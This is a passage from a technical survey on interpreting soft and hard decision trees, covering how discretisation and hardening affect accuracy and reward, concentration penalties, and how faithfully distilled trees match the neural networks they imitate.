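How much this objection weakens Frosst and Hinton's argument depends on what the reader wants to know. The filter is the right thing to look at to learn how the tree will treat an input. In the first example, raising $x_2$ by one lowers the score by one, which the pattern $(1, 0)$ would not show. But a reader who wants to know what distinguishes an 8 from a 3, or one type of Connect4 game from another, can be misled by the filter even when the tree classifies perfectly. Frosst and Hinton say that the Connect4 filter lets them "learn something about the nature of the game", but a filter alone doesn't support this kind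 of conclusion.

The problem may be less severe for digits than for brain recordings. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, attribute it to high correlations between the inputs, weak signals and the large number of inputs. Images of digits have hundreds of pixels, and neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, but the digit is usually clear. Haufe and colleagues also made the disturbance in their simulation six times as large as the signal. Still, correlation alone makes individual weights unreliable. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every image, the weights 5 and −4 have the same effect as 1 and 0. A reader would see a strong contrast in the first filter and a weak one in the second, though the node makes the same decisions with both.

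### What a router's name explains

With the greedy walk, an adaptive neural tree's prediction also depends only on one path, which passes through few routers. The decisions are hard to understand because each router is a small network that works on learned features. Making the routers smaller doesn't solve this. In MNIST-C, a router's convolutional layer has only 625 weights, fewer than one filter of a soft tree, but a reader would first have to understand the transformer that computed its inputs.

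A reader can see which classes go down each branch. Tanno and colleagues draw a small chart of the classes at every node, and they report that many routers separate the classes with very high confidence. They used these charts to recognise the division into man-made and natural objects in one of their trees. The charts can also help locate an error. If the tree classifies a plane as a bird, the reader can check whether the plane went down the natural branch at the root or stayed with the vehicles until later. The length of the path may also be informative. All the trees Tanno and colleagues drew are unbalanced, and they suggest that some images are easier to classify than others and need less computation, though they don't test this.

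People chose the name "man-made" after seeing which classes the router sent down that branch, so the name summarises the router's results but doesn't explain why a particular photograph went there. Saying that a plane took the branch because it is man-made assumes that the router responds to some property that man-made objects share. It might instead respond to straight edges, or to the sky and water behind planes and ships. Any of these could produce a similar chart, because many properties divide a collection of only ten classes in the same way.

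Testing the router on photographs of other things would help to separate these possibilities. If the name is right, the router should send chairs and bridges down the same branch as cars, and mushrooms down the same branch as frogs. A photograph of a plane on grass should still go with the vehicles. If the router passed such tests, the name would describe its behaviour fairly, and a reader could use it to predict where the router will send a new image. But the computation behind the decision would still be as hard to follow as in any other network.

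### A user study with simplified trees

Silva and colleagues tested whether people can follow a tree by giving 15 participants an online questionnaire about three models for cart pole: a decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which one branch of every test leads directly to an action) and a neural network. Every participant received five states of the cart and pole for each model, traced the model's calculation by hand and predicted its action. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7.

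Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network (p < 0.0001 in each case) and finished significantly faster with them. The differences in time were very consistent, with a Friedman's Q of 26. The maximum for 15 people and three models is 30, which would require everyone to have the same order from fastest to slowest. Silva and colleagues do not report how often the predictions were correct, so their study shows that people found the tree and the list easier and quicker to use, but not that they understood these models better.

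Silva and colleagues trained soft trees, then discretised them for the study. At each node they kept only the feature with the largest weight and turned the probability into a yes-or-no test, and at each leaf they kept only one action. The participants therefore compared a network with trees of single-threshold tests, such as whether the pole's angle exceeds a certain value, rather than with soft trees.

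Silva and colleagues had simplified the network too, binarising its weights so that participants could do the arithmetic. When participants saw the full network at the end, they consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it. But the full network had no hidden layer and was shown without activation functions, so it computed only weighted sums of the four measurements. Each node of a soft tree also computes a weighted sum before it applies the sigmoid. The participants' reaction is therefore some reason to expect that people would also struggle with the original soft tree, even with only four inputs.

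## Making the splits sparse and hard

Researchers use three operations to make a soft tree more like an ordinary one, whose tests are easier to read. Concentration moves most of a filter's weight onto a few features but leaves the split soft. Hardening makes the split all-or-nothing but keeps the whole weighted sum. Discretisation hardens the split and reduces it to a threshold on one feature. Hardening can leave a tree's performance almost unchanged, while discretisation can make a good tree useless.

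### What hardening costs

A hardened node sends an input right if $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$ is positive and left otherwise. The sigmoid is above 1/2 for the same inputs, so the hardened node takes the soft node's more likely branch. Apart from ties, every input reaches the same leaf as under the greedy walk and gets the same class, even if each leaf keeps only its most probable class.

The accuracy lost by hardening is therefore the difference in accuracy between the greedy walk and the rule the soft tree used before. A tree that already uses the greedy walk loses no accuracy. For a tree that averages its leaves, the loss can be small. For example, single-path prediction lowered the accuracy of the adaptive neural trees for images by at most 0.06 percentage points.

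The loss of accuracy from hardening can also be larger. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* calls hardening "freezing" and measures its effect on accuracy separately. The data are 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes of about equal size, and the soft tree has 63 inner nodes. The table shows test accuracy for different temperatures $T$ of the sigmoid, where $T = 1/\beta$.

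| Temperature during training | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

The test set contains 2,000 points. At a fixed temperature of 1, hardening reduced the number of correct predictions by 145. When the temperature fell gradually from 1 to 0.01, it reduced the number by one. Training at 0.01 from the beginning worked badly, because such a steep sigmoid is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent little to work with. The gradual schedule is

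$$T(s) = T_0 \left(\frac{T_{\min}}{T_0}\right)^{s/S}$$

where $s$ is the current stage and $S$ the number of stages. With 100 stages from 1 to 0.01, the temperature falls by about 4.5% per stage.

Lowering the temperature gradually during training helps because the filters and leaves can adapt as the splits become sharper. Lowering it only after training would not have this benefit. It would multiply every score by a positive number, which cannot change the score's sign, so the hardened tree would stay the same. The soft tree would become more like the hardened tree, and its accuracy would fall from 90.35% towards the hardened tree's 83.10%.

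A hardened tree is a hard oblique tree. On the same data, a hard oblique tree grown by Murthy and colleagues' method reached only 59.75%, although it had at most 16 leaves instead of 64. Soft training may be a good way to obtain a hard oblique tree, but confirming this would require a comparison at equal size.

### Pruning a hardened tree

Hardening also makes it possible to remove branches that no input can reach. In a soft tree, every leaf has a path probability above zero. In a hardened tree, one node may require $x_1 + x_2 > 5$ and a later node on the same path $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, so no input can satisfy both. The bridge study's program uses linear programming to find such contradictions. It also removes nodes whose weights are all close to zero, where the bias alone determines the branch, and merges neighbouring leaves that give the same answer.

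For bridges, the tree chooses one of five actions each year, from doing nothing to replacing a steel girder. Its inputs are the shares of the girders in each of four conditions. Training included an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the weights and pushes many of them towards zero. The soft tree began with about a thousand inner nodes, and after hardening and pruning only one was left. It recommends a repair if

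$$5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0$$

and simple maintenance otherwise, where $s_1$ is the share in the best condition and $s_2$ the share in the second best. In simulations, this rule led to an average life-cycle cost of 1,594 units, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network. Almost the whole tree was unnecessary for this task, at least under the costs and rates of decay that the simulation assumed.

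Even a single oblique split is easy to misread. The study suggests that maintenance may be enough if more of the bridge is in the best condition than in the second best. But with $s_1 = 0.6$ and $s_2 = 0.2$, the sum is $-0.58$ and the rule recommends a repair. The rule is almost a threshold on $s_1$ alone. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, it changes to maintenance once $s_1$ passes a value between 0.68 and 0.71, depending on $s_2$. The second weight is so small that discretising this node would change the decision only for bridges in that range.

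### From a weighted sum to one feature

Most filters don't put so much of their weight on one feature. Suppose a node has the weights 0.6 and 0.5 and a bias of 0. For the input $(1, -1.5)$, the score is $0.6 - 0.75 = -0.15$, so the left branch is more likely. Discretisation keeps only the first feature, which gives the test $x_1 > 0$, and the input goes right. Sharper splits don't fix this mismatch. At $\beta = 20$, the soft node sends 95% of the probability left, but the test still sends the input right.

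It is possible to calculate how often this happens in a simple case. If the features are independent and normally distributed around 0 with equal variance, and the bias is 0, the hardened node and the test on feature $k$ choose different branches for a share

$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \frac{|w_k|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

of all inputs, where $\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert$ is the length of the filter. This is 22% for the weights 0.6 and 0.5. It rises to 38% for eight equal weights and 49% for 784 equal weights, when the one-feature test is hardly better than tossing a coin. The disagreements also accumulate along a path. If each of seven nodes disagreed on 22% of inputs independently, only about 17% of inputs would take the same branch at all seven, though a different leaf may still give the same class.

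Silva and colleagues prepared the trees for their user study by keeping one feature at each node and one action at each leaf, and others have adopted their procedure. At each node, it sets the selected feature's weight to 1 and all the others to 0, then divides the threshold by the selected feature's old weight so that the feature can be compared directly with the result.

As printed, the selection formula takes the largest signed weight, so it can pass over a large negative one. At the root of the soft cart-pole tree from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, it selects the pole's angle, with a weight of 0.94, over the cart's position, whose weight of −1.14 is larger in absolute value. If all the weights are negative, the formula selects the one closest to zero, and replacing that weight with 1 reverses the direction of the test. A program may still handle signs correctly,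 so checking whether this contributed to an experiment's losses requires the code it used.

Even with absolute values, a weight would still depend on the feature's unit. If the cart's position were measured in centimetres instead of metres, the soft node could make the same decisions, but discretisation would select a different feature.

### How much trees lose

Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, trained soft trees to imitate controllers for two simulated tasks, cart pole and lunar lander. The controllers were readable programs written by hand, not neural networks. In lunar lander, a program lands a spacecraft using eight measurements and four possible actions. Each controller produced 10,000 runs of training data, and a tree's accuracy was the share of situations in which it chose the controller's action.

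Ding and colleagues then applied Silva and colleagues' procedure, using the same printed formula. On cart pole, the accuracy of a tree of depth 2 fell from 94.1% to 49.7%, about the same as guessing between two actions. Trees of depth 3 and 4 did no better. On lunar lander, the accuracy of a tree of depth 7 fell from 88.9% to 62.7%.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues trained soft trees by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of examples. Silva and colleagues had done the same. The table compares rewards from all three studies. On cart pole, the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. On lunar lander, a higher reward is better, and a crash usually gives a negative total.

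| Study | Task | Soft tree | Discretised tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, depth 2 | Cart pole | 500 | 39.9 |
| Marton and colleagues | Cart pole | 500 | 128 |
| Silva and colleagues | Cart pole | 500 | 499.5 |
| Ding and colleagues, depth 7 | Lunar lander | 194.2 | −233.4 |
| Marton and colleagues | Lunar lander | −124 | −221 |
| Silva and colleagues | Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 |

All the discretised trees did badly on lunar lander, but on cart pole their results range from near-perfect to useless. Silva and colleagues' tree still worked on cart pole after discretisation, and participants in their user study saw a working tree. They had tried several tree sizes and reported the best, while Marton and colleagues tuned their soft trees without considering how well they would perform once discretised. None of the three studies explains the difference in results, so a soft tree's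 reward is a poor guide to the reward of its discretised version.

A rule that Ding and colleagues quote for cart pole suggests why the loss can be so large. It pushes the cart right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$ and left otherwise, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ is the speed at which the angle changes. Discretisation would keep the angle, which has the larger weight, and drop the speed. But the angle of a well-balanced pole is tiny, so the speed often determines the sign of the sum. With an angle of 0.02 and a speed of −0.15, the sum is −0.09 and the rule pushes left, whereas a test on the angle alone ignores the pole's motion and pushes right. This is only a possible explanation, because Ding and colleagues did not trace the cause of their trees' failure.

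A more accurate tree can also earn a lower reward, because a few wrong actions at critical moments can do more harm than many minor mistakes. Among Ding and colleagues' discretised trees for lunar lander, the depth-7 tree had the highest accuracy and nearly the lowest reward. A depth-5 tree agreed with the controller only 51.6% of the time but earned a reward of −93.7.

Marton and colleagues measured the loss across all their control tasks with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value above 0.8 is a large effect. The value was 3.13 for discretised soft trees and 0.04 for undiscretised ones, so almost none of the difference came from moving from training to testing. Discretisation also reduced the reward in tasks without physical measurements. In one small grid world, where the inputs are objects on neighbouring squares, the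 reward fell from 0.953 to 0.381. In another, it fell only from 0.954 to 0.932.

### Concentrating the filters during training

One remedy is to train the tree so that each filter depends mainly on a few features. Yang first converts the weights of each node into shares and then measures how unequal they are:

$$\rho_j = \frac{|w_j|}{\sum_k |w_k|}, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_j \rho_j^2 - 1/d}{1 - 1/d}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}$$

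The concentration $C$ is 0 if all $d$ features have equal shares and 1 if one feature has all the weight. The effective number of features, $N_{\text{eff}}$, expresses the same information as a count. It is 1.98 for the weights 0.6 and 0.5, and 1.22 for 0.9 and 0.1. During training, Yang adds $\lambda(1 - \bar C)$ to the loss, where $\bar C$ is the average concentration over all nodes and $\lambda$ is a chosen constant.

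This penalty depends only on the shares, whereas an L1 penalty can also be reduced by shrinking all the weights together, which makes the splits softer when $\beta$ is fixed. The table compares both penalties with an L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, on chemical measurements of wines (13 features) and small images of digits (64 pixels). The figures are averages over five runs.

| Penalty | Wine: effective features | Wine: accuracy | Digits: effective features | Digits: accuracy |
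|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 100% | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| L1 | 5.23 | 100% | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| L2 | 8.49 | 100% | 43.25 | 96.0% |
| Concentration | 1.54 | 93.9% | 9.06 | 94.6% |

On Wine, the drop in accuracy amounts to about two extra errors on a test set of 36 wines. On Digits, all three trees trained with a penalty were more accurate than the one without, and the tree with concentrated filters was slightly less accurate than the other two, so the gain probably comes from regularisation in general rather than from concentration. Yang used a stronger concentration penalty for Wine than for Digits but the same L1 penalty for both, so a stronger L1 penalty might have produced sparser filters than the table shows.

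The number of effective features on Digits also varies widely between nodes. The average is 9.06, but if every node had the average concentration of 0.66, each would have only about 1.5. Some filters must therefore still be spread over many pixels, while others depend almost entirely on one.

These trees remain soft and oblique, and Yang regards this as an advantage because the tree that people inspect is the one that makes the predictions. But a reader who summarises a node by its main feature informally discretises it. For a node with the average values on Wine, the disagreement formula gives about 8% with the concentration penalty and 32% without it. This is a rough estimate, because real measurements are correlated and the biases are not zero. The penalty would make such summaries much safer, but they could still be wrong at several nodes along a path. Yang did not test one-feature rules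 taken from these trees and names this as future work.

### Testing learned features

Ding and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the cascading decision tree, which is two soft trees in sequence. Each leaf of the first tree contains a few linear formulas that calculate new features from the original inputs. The second tree then tests these features. The idea came from the hand-written controller for lunar lander, which first calculates how much the spacecraft should turn and how much it should hover, then chooses an action from these two numbers. Written as an ordinary tree, this controller repeats the same tests on several branches.

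Sharing the formulas can save many parameters. Suppose $M$ filters each have $R$ weights, and together form a matrix $W$. A cascading tree replaces this with

$$W = W' A$$

where $A$ calculates $K$ new features and $W'$ contains the tests on them. This needs $MK + KR$ numbers instead of $MR$. Ding and colleagues say the model remains as expressive, but the equation can hold exactly only if all $M$ filters are combinations of the same $K$ formulas. On lunar lander this restriction did no harm. A cascading tree with 216 parameters reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for a soft tree with 1,655.

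Discretisation harmed cascading trees much less on cart pole. The accuracy of one with depths 1 and 2 fell from 95.4% to 83.8%, but it still received an average reward of 497.8. On lunar lander, the tree with 216 parameters fell to 64.6%, slightly better than any discretised soft tree, but two of the four cascading trees fell to 46.8% and 35.9%, worse than all the soft trees. This contradicts Ding and colleagues' statement that cascading trees were consistently more accurate both before and after discretisation. Little of the loss can come from hardening, because cascading trees already make their predictions from the most probable leaf of each component.

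A discretised cascading tree is also less simple than it appears, because the number its second tree compares with a threshold is a weighted sum of the original inputs. For cart pole, this sum is easy to read because it consists mostly of the pole's angle and speed, as in the hand-written rule. But the discretised tree for lunar lander with depths 3 and 2 still has 128 weights in its formulas, and a reader must follow the first tree to know which of them apply.

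### Training hard trees directly

A program can train a tree under the restrictions that its final form will have, instead of simplifying it afterwards. Yang reports that Paleja and colleagues did this in 2022 with differentiable crispification, which learns splits on one or a few features during training. Vos and Verwer (2024) say in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that this reduces the loss from discretisation, but that the method uses linear functions at the leaves to keep its trees small and effective. Such leaves are experts in Jordan and Jacobs's sense, so some of the complexity moves from the splits to the leaves.

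Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains a tree that is hard and axis-aligned throughout. Each node stores a selection score and a threshold for every feature. The program picks the feature with the highest score, uses a sigmoid to compare that feature's value with its threshold, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the program ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient, a technique called the straight-through operator. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* applies the same technique to ordinary tabular data.

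Because SYMPOL needs no conversion after training, its Cohen's $d$ was only −0.02. It reached the full reward of 500 on cart pole, and its pruned trees averaged 50.5 nodes, including leaves. However, its gradients are only approximate, because they are calculated as if the tree's decisions were smooth. Training is also less stable, because changing a split near the root can send many inputs to different leaves. To address this, Marton and colleagues collected progressively more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. Restricting each test to one feature may still reduce performance. On lunar lander, SYMPOL scored −57, better than their undiscretised soft tree but far below the neural network's 241.

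Marton and colleagues found a mistake in one of SYMPOL's trees by reading it. The task was to cross a small grid with patches of lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The program solved it every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the program got stuck. A new tree trained with random positions contained tests for the goal and solved the changed task. Reading the first tree correctly predicted a failure on new inputs, which is better evidence than a plausible description of a filter, although this is a single example on a very simple task.

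Vos and Verwer avoid computing gradients through the tree. Their method, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. It runs this policy for 10,000 steps and calculates which action probabilities should rise or fall to increase the reward. It then fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities, using the standard greedy algorithm for regression trees, and keeps this tree only if it improves the training objective. Every ten rounds, DTPO tests a version of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and at the end it returns the best version tested.

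Each new tree replaces the old one, so it has to relearn everything from the current batch of experience. Vos and Verwer therefore need large batches to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned earlier. With at most 16 leaves, DTPO's trees averaged 493.75 on cart pole, about the same as the 492.62 of a neural network trained with a similar method. On the pendulum swing-up task, they scored −628, compared with −149 for the network. VIPER, an older method that trains a neural network and then a tree to imitate it, scored −207 with the same limit on leaves. A tree of this size can therefore control the pendulum fairly well, and most of DTPO's shortfall must come from its training.

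## How often the tree agrees with the network

Frosst and Hinton reported the accuracy of their trees but not their fidelity. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, define fidelity for a stated distribution of inputs. For a tree $T$, a network $N$ and inputs $\mathbf{x}$ with true labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

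$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big[T(\mathbf{x}) = N(\mathbf{x})\big], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big[T(\mathbf{x}) = y\big]$$

Measuring fidelity, unlike measuring accuracy, does not require the true labels, so a programmer can use any inputs that the network accepts, including unlabelled or artificial ones. But the result applies only to inputs like those tested. A tree that matches a network on 97% of neatly scanned digits may match it much less often on blurred ones.

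### What Frosst and Hinton's accuracies imply

The accuracies that Frosst and Hinton reported limit the fidelity of their trees, as a short calculation shows. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the distilled tree made 324 errors and its teacher made 79. They disagree least often if the tree repeats all the teacher's errors with the same wrong digits, which leaves 324 − 79 = 245 images on which only the tree is wrong. They disagree most often if they are never wrong about the same image, which gives 324 + 79 = 403 disagreements. For any two models with error rates $e_T$ and $e_N$ on the same test data,

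$$|e_T - e_N| \;\le\; \Pr[T(\mathbf{x}) \ne N(\mathbf{x})] \;\le\; e_T + e_N$$

On MNIST, the tree and the teacher must therefore disagree on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the test images. On Letter, where the tree's error rate is 19.0% and the teacher's is 4.1%, they must disagree on between 14.9% and 23.1% of the examples. We calculated these ranges from the error rates rather than measuring disagreement directly. We can't do the same for Connect4 because Frosst and Hinton didn't report the teacher's accuracy.

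The range of possible fidelity is narrow when the teacher is almost perfect. On MNIST, the tree's fidelity cannot differ from its accuracy by more than 0.79 percentage points. But this calculation does not show whether the tree repeats the teacher's errors on the 79 images that the teacher gets wrong. The tree reproduces all of these errors if it disagrees with the teacher on 245 images, and none of them if it disagrees on 403, which is still a fidelity of almost 96%. Anyone using the tree to find the network's mistakes would need to know its fidelity on these 79 images separately.

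### Classes, probabilities and rewards

Fidelity compares only the class that each model ranks first. Suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.55 of being a 3 and 0.45 of being an 8. One tree gives 0.48 and 0.52, and another gives 0.99 and 0.01. The first tree disagrees with the network about the class but is close to its probabilities, while the second agrees about the class and is far too confident. A common measure of the difference in probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

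$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{\hat{y}_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the tree's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Here it is 0.01 for the first tree and 1.39 for the second.

The right measure of agreement depends on how people use the network. Matching its top class is enough if they act on that class alone, but the tree should also match its probabilities if they send uncertain cases to a specialist. Matching the probabilities is difficult for a soft tree that predicts from a single leaf. With 256 constant leaves, it has only 256 different outputs, whereas the network can give every image slightly different probabilities.

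Agreement on the class can also be high because one class is common. Suppose a network flags 20 of 1,000 patients as being at high risk. A tree that flags nobody and a tree that flags 20 patients, 10 of whom the network also flagged, both agree with the network on 98% of the patients. The $F_1$ score combines the share of the tree's flags that match the network's with the share of the network's flags that the tree reproduces. It is 0 for the first tree and 0.5 for the second.

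For a controller, which chooses an action at every step of a task, researchers often report the reward instead of agreement. A high reward shows that a tree can do the task, but very different controllers can earn the same reward. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 38,531 parameters that always earned the maximum reward of 200 on cart pole. A hard tree with 6 parameters also averaged 200.

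A tree can even earn a higher reward than the network it was extracted from. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted a tree for lunar lander that earned an average reward of 233, compared with 149 for the network. They suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The higher reward is useful if the tree will replace the network, but it is a warning if the tree is a surrogate meant to explain the network, because a tree that always acted like the network would earn the same average reward.

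The opposite can happen as well, since a few wrong actions may ruin a run. After one mistake, the tree may reach a state that the network never visited, and therefore one for which it has no training examples. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a known bound on the damage. If a tree disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the network visits, its expected cost over a task of $T$ steps can exceed the network's by up to

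$$T^2 \varepsilon$$

The tree can make a mistake at any of $T$ steps, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With 200 steps and 99% agreement, the bound on lost reward is 400. This is more than the total reward available on cart pole, so the bound doesn't guarantee any reward even at 99% agreement. Most trees do much better than this worst case.

Li, Yu and colleagues also compared trees for the video game Pong by how closely the states they visited resembled the network's. On this measure, where lower is better, a tree trained with their method scored 0.087 and one trained with VIPER scored 0.345, although both played about equally well. A third tree, trained only on states that the network had visited, was equivalent in fidelity by their account but lost its games with an average score of −7.6, compared with 21.0. Trees with similar rewards can therefore differ in fidelity, and vice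 versa.

### Soft trees that imitate controllers

*Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees* (Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues, 2019) applied Frosst and Hinton's method to networks trained by reinforcement learning, to make the networks' behaviour easier to interpret. Dahlin and colleagues list it among several works that focused on performance. They object that reward alone doesn't show how well a tree matches a network, particularly if the tree gets less reward, so their own study measures agreement directly.

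They trained soft and hard trees of depths 2 to 9 on the actions of two networks, one controlling cart pole and the other mountain car. In mountain car, a weak car has to rock backwards to gain enough speed to climb a hill. To measure agreement, they compared the actions of tree and network at every point on a regular grid of possible states. In the table, a tree matches the network's reward if their rewards are equal within the 95% confidence intervals.

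| | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements / actions | 2 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| Training examples | 167,085 | 148,452 |
| States in the grid | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Soft tree with the highest agreement | Depth 5 | Depth 9 |
| Agreement of hard trees | Rises with depth | Almost the same at every depth |
| Soft trees that match the network's reward | Depth 5 | Depths 2 to 5 and 7 |
| Hard trees that match or exceed it | Depths 7 to 9 | All except depth 3 |

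On the mountain car task, the soft tree that agreed most often with the network also earned the reward closest to the network's. Deeper soft trees agreed less often, apparently because they overfitted the network's labels, while hard trees kept improving with depth. So soft trees do not always imitate a network better than hard trees do, even though each test in a soft tree can use all the measurements.

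On cart pole, the soft tree of depth 9 agreed most often but is missing from the list of trees with full reward. The paper's discussion contradicts this, stating that the soft trees that agreed more often than the hard ones also matched the network's reward, except at depth 6. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the grid contains many states that a good controller rarely meets, since every run starts with the cart near the centre and the pole almost upright. The grid also leaves out states that do occur, because it covers speeds only between −0.05 and 0.05, and a single push in the standard version of the task changes the cart's speed by about 0.2. The same trees might rank differently if agreement were measured on states from actual runs.

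In a third task, a program steered a racing car using images of 96 × 96 pixels. The soft trees never completed the task. Hard trees of depth 16 or more agreed with the network almost perfectly on single tracks, but this result may be too optimistic. The test images were a random tenth of the images from the same laps used for training, and the car always started at the same point, so many test images probably had near-copies in the training set.

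Reward is still the main measure in some newer work. Ringer and Tokic extracted hard trees with up to 1,024 leaves from networks for ten control tasks, then removed branches as long as the reward stayed high enough. One step merges neighbouring leaves that choose the same action, which changes no decisions and so cannot affect fidelity. The other steps replace whole branches with a single action. These can make the tree agree less with the network without lowering the reward, and a test of reward alone would not detect this. For a two-legged walking robot, even before pruning, the tree earned a reward of 1,815, compared with 3,917 for the network.

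### Asking the network for more labels

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm gives a tree's lower nodes more data by having the network label artificial inputs. Inputs that reach a particular node can be hard to find. The born-again tree, an older method, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that end up at other nodes. If one input in 256 reaches a node, this method has to draw about 256,000 inputs to get 1,000 that reach it.

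Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid this waste. Their program fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs, with the features independent within each distribution. The tests leading to a node restrict each feature to an interval, so the program can draw values directly from those intervals. The model being explained then labels these inputs, and the program looks for the threshold on one feature that most reduces the Gini impurity. It splits the leaf with the greatest reduction and repeats until the tree reaches a chosen size.

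They compared these trees with CART trees, which learn only from the original inputs, labeled by the model. The table shows their results for neural networks. The scores measure how well each tree matches the network's outputs on test data, not the true answers.

| Data set | Measure | CART | New sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | $F_1$ (higher is better) | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology | $F_1$ | 0.964 | 0.997 |
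| Prostate cancer | $F_1$ | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Fuel economy of cars | Squared error (lower is better) | 2.59 | 2.37 |
| Student grades | Squared error | 5.10 | 4.27 |

The sampling method did better in all these cases, and also for random forests and two controllers, but some of the improvements were small. For a mountain-car controller, agreement rose from 78.6% to 81.3%. How closely the tree matches also depends on the model it imitates. On the student grades, the tree's squared error relative to a random forest was 0.40, about a tenth of its error relative to the network. A forest may be easier for a tree to imitate because it consists of ordinary trees, although on the dermatology data the network was easier to imitate.

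Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would produce with unlimited samples. This ideal tree may still disagree with the network. More queries remove the errors caused by too little data, but not those caused by a tree that is too small or by single-feature thresholds that fit the network's boundaries badly.

### Why imitation stops short

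A student may fail to match its teacher even when it has enough capacity to do so. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) tested neural network students, some with the same architecture as their teachers. These could in principle have copied their teachers exactly, but their predictions were often very different. The student's restricted form therefore can't be the only cause of disagreement. A soft tree is restricted in form, and it also depends on gradient descent, which may not find the tree that best matches the network.

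Stanton and colleagues also enlarged the training set for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with artificial images from a generative model. The student's fidelity rose, but its accuracy on test images fell. Frosst and Hinton suggested a similar step for trees, in which the network labels synthetic inputs for the tree to train on. If trees behave like these students, the extra images would make the tree a more faithful surrogate for the network but a less accurate classifier, which is a drawback if the tree is meant to replace the network.

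Two studies differ on whether agreeing with the teacher makes a student better at its task. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined students with the same architecture as their teachers, trained on data sets of different sizes. Students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though none agreed completely. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and task performance for language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems. Neither study used trees, but their results are a good reason not to infer a distilled tree's fidelity from its improved accuracy.

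### Networks that are easier to imitate

Another way to raise fidelity is to change the network instead of the tree. Tree regularisation, which Wu and others introduced in 2018, penalises a network during training if a tree needs many tests to imitate it. At intervals, the program labels the training inputs with the current network, fits an ordinary decision tree to them and computes the average number of tests that an input passes through. Because this average has no usable gradient, a second, small network learns to predict it from the first network's weights, and gradient descent uses the predictions.

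One small tree may be too simple for all inputs. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, divide the inputs into regions that people already understand, such as intensive-care patients with different degrees of illness, and fit a separate tree in each region. The training objective becomes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \max_r \mathrm{APL}_r$$

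where $\mathrm{APL}_r$ is the average path length in region $r$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They penalise the longest average path because a penalty on the sum made some regions trivial and left others complicated. In practice they use a smoother version of the maximum that can act on several regions at once, which made training about ten times faster.

The resulting trees agreed with their networks on 87.6% to 91.0% of examples across six data sets, and on 90.0% for the intensive-care data. Wu and colleagues call perfect fidelity undesirable, because the network would then have learned nothing beyond the tree. They want the network to follow the tree in most cases and use its greater flexibility for difficult ones. This is a reasonable way to design a classifier, but it weakens the explanation in difficult cases, where people may need it most. A doctor who consults the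 tree about a difficult patient is more likely to be looking at a case where the network decides differently.

*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) uses a simpler penalty that needs no second network. The penalty pushes most of the network's weights towards zero and makes the weight vectors within each layer nearly perpendicular, so that the network's boundaries look more like those of an ordinary tree. Fidelity rose from 81% to 92% on hospital readmission data and from 89% to 94% on Titanic passenger data, and stayed at 98% on mushroom data.

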